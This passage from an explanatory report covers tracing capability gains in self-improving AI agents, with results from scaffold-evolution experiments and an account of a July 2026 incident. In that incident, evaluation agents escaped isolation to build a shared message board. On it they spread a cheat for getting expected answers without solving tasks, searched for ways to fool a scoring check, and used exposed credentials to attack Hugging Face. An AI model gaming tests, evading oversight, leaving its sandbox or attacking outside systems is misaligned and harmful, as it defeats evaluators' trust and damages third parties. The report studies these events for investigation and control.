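Zhang and colleagues also ran the original and evolved scaffolds with models that the program had not used during the SWE-bench run:

| Model | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

Moving from the original agent to the evolved one with Claude 3.7 Sonnet adds 39.5 points. The new scaffold alone adds 30, the new model alone subtracts 1, and the interaction between the two adds 10.5. This is the reverse of the March and June example. An observer who knew only that a newer Claude model had been released between two sightings might have credited it with the whole improvement, although it had no measurable effect without the new scaffold.

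The improvements carry over to other models, as the researchers conclude, but with o3-mini the scaffold added only 10 points instead of 30. This 20-point difference is about three times its standard error if each score comes from 200 separate tasks, so much of the benefit seems specific to Claude. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scaffold added 10.5 points more than the original 30, but that difference is less than twice its standard error and could be chance. Because a scaffold's contribution depends on the model, investigators should measure it with the model that the agent actually used.

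The evolved agents also did better on the benchmark they had not evolved on. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that had evolved there. The agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the original agent. The first result is good evidence of a general improvement in coding, but the second is weak evidence.

#### What the agents did and what people built

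Scores could rise even if agents were not getting better at improving themselves, because a single unchanging editor could produce a series of better agents. In a version of the system run to test this, the original agent made every modification. Scores rose at first but soon leveled off, and they ended below those of the full system. This supports the claim that better agents are also better editors.

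In another comparison, the program kept no archive and always modified the latest working version. It also did worse, because one bad change made later improvements harder. In the full SWE-bench run, two agents in the lineage leading to the best agent scored lower than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56, before scores recovered. Two sightings, one just before such a drop and one just after it, would suggest decline in a lineage that was improving overall.

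Investigators who find a population on the internet can't rerun its history with a fixed editor. But they could give the March and June agents the same simple scaffold to improve, then test both revised scaffolds with the same model. If the June agent consistently produced the better scaffold, that would be evidence that it had become better at improving scaffolds.

People wrote the original agent, chose the benchmark, and set the rules for selecting parents and maintaining the archive, which the agents could not change. The agents also did not have to find servers, pay for computing or avoid deletion. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a substantial amount in model fees. The experiment shows that agents can improve their own scaffolds when people supply a target score and keep the good versions. A population without an operator would need some substitute for both, and survival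 alone may be a poor substitute because it selects for hiding as much as for skill.

#### Later systems

Newer systems let the agents change some of the fixed parts. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents, a 2026 system, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too, as the earlier Gödel Agent did. If agents like these were found in the wild, investigators would have to compare the modification procedures as well as the agents they produced.

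*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two other approaches. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure calculated over a clade, which is an agent and all its descendants. This is useful for lineage analysis because an agent with a mediocre score may still have excellent descendants. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own scaffold, particularly its tools, while working on a task. Later agents inherit such a change only if something saves the new tools and passes them on, so a snapshot taken mid-task could contain a "version" that never had any descendants.

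### Recorded histories as controls

Before using any of these methods on an unknown population, investigators should test them on one with a recorded history. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be a good positive control because its agents are known to have become more capable. Its archive records which agent produced which, and Zhang and colleagues said they would publish the code changes and logs. An analyst could take ten agents from the archive, hide the records, and see whether the method recovers their order, detects the improvement and attributes it to the scaffold.

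The evolutionary activity statistics would need adjusting for this test. The archive never deletes a working agent, so the counters would mostly measure each variant's age. Counting each variant's descendants would work better. This should show selection for high scores, which did occur, but only because people wrote the selection rule.

Negative controls are just as important. Air and colleagues sent a chain of copies through four countries, with small differences in setup and no instruction to the agents to improve. A method that finds growing ability there is probably counting those differences as progress. For a third kind of control, researchers could swap in a new public model halfway through an otherwise unchanged run. A good method should detect the improvement and attribute it to the upstream release.

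### Shared notes in the Hugging Face incident

Agents can also become more capable as a group without anyone editing a model or a scaffold. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well agents exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages in a shared software repository, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

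The most detailed account of the agents' behavior is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They examined over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

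Many of the agents had tasks that could not be completed in the intended way. On the evening of 8 July, one of them posted a request for help on a message board. Within an hour, an agent had suggested a way to work out the expected answer to any task without solving it, and another agent later confirmed that it worked. Three hours after the request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that the agents had this universal cheat within four hours. Any agent that read the board could then give the expected answer to a task it could not solve honestly.

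Sharing discoveries helps because only one agent has to make each one. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of making a certain discovery in a day. Among 500 agents, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. About five agents would have the discovery at the end of the day without a message board, but if they had a board, all 500 could have it within minutes of the first agent making it.

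The attack on Hugging Face followed this pattern. One agent found working login credentials exposed online and posted them on the agents' board. The next day the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and a second agent reproduced the method and shared it. The proportion of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% that day.

#### Copying and reinvention

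The notes spread ways of working as well as discoveries. On 9 July, an agent created a directory as a personal mailbox, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created its own mailbox, apparently without having seen the first. The practice then spread, and the investigators found an agent that had examined another agent's mailbox and explicitly decided to copy it. From the directory names alone, the second mailbox would look like a descendant of the first. The investigators could tell copying from reinvention only because they had the agents' reasoning.

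Some agents left detailed notes for others. The agent that started the board sent a file of its findings to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. The newer agent noted that it could skip work its "predecessor" had already done, and it went on to assign work to hundreds of other agents. After the period that METR studied, a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a message-signing method that earlier agents had introduced. The method had survived in the notes, so comparing the agents' weights and scaffolds would not have revealed where it came from.

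#### How much the notes helped

Wrong ideas also spread through the board. The agents believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had cheated to get. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool this check, but they found no general method during the period studied. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

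METR says it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. Some experiments depended on cooperation. Certain agents risked failing their own tasks to send back information about the scoring process, which would have been pointless for an agent working alone. But more agents joined on 10 and 11 July, and some had larger budgets, so part of the later progress may have come from additional computing. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and warn that those agents may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the activity was.

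A controlled test could separate these causes. Researchers would give new copies of the same agent a set of tasks in three conditions: with the shared notes, with no notes, and with unrelated notes of equal length. The tasks should be new, so that an agent can't look up the answers. METR could not have run this test on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

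#### Whether the weights stayed fixed

The July runs were evaluations, which normally don't train the model, so the rapid progress on the board very probably came from the notes and not from new weights. The agents' readiness to build a board is harder to explain. OpenAI reports that agents had created an earlier message board during training runs in May, and that OpenAI trained the internal research model while that board was available.

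On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a new copy of the repository, which erased the messages on the old board. Two days later, agents had built another. They could not have read the old notes, but training might have left them more inclined to look for other agents and leave messages. Alternatively, any sufficiently persistent model might have done the same. Researchers could test this by running one version of the model from before May and one from after in the same setting, each with an empty repository. If only the later version regularly built a board, the habit had probably passed from the shared notes into the weights, and deleting the notes would no longer remove it.
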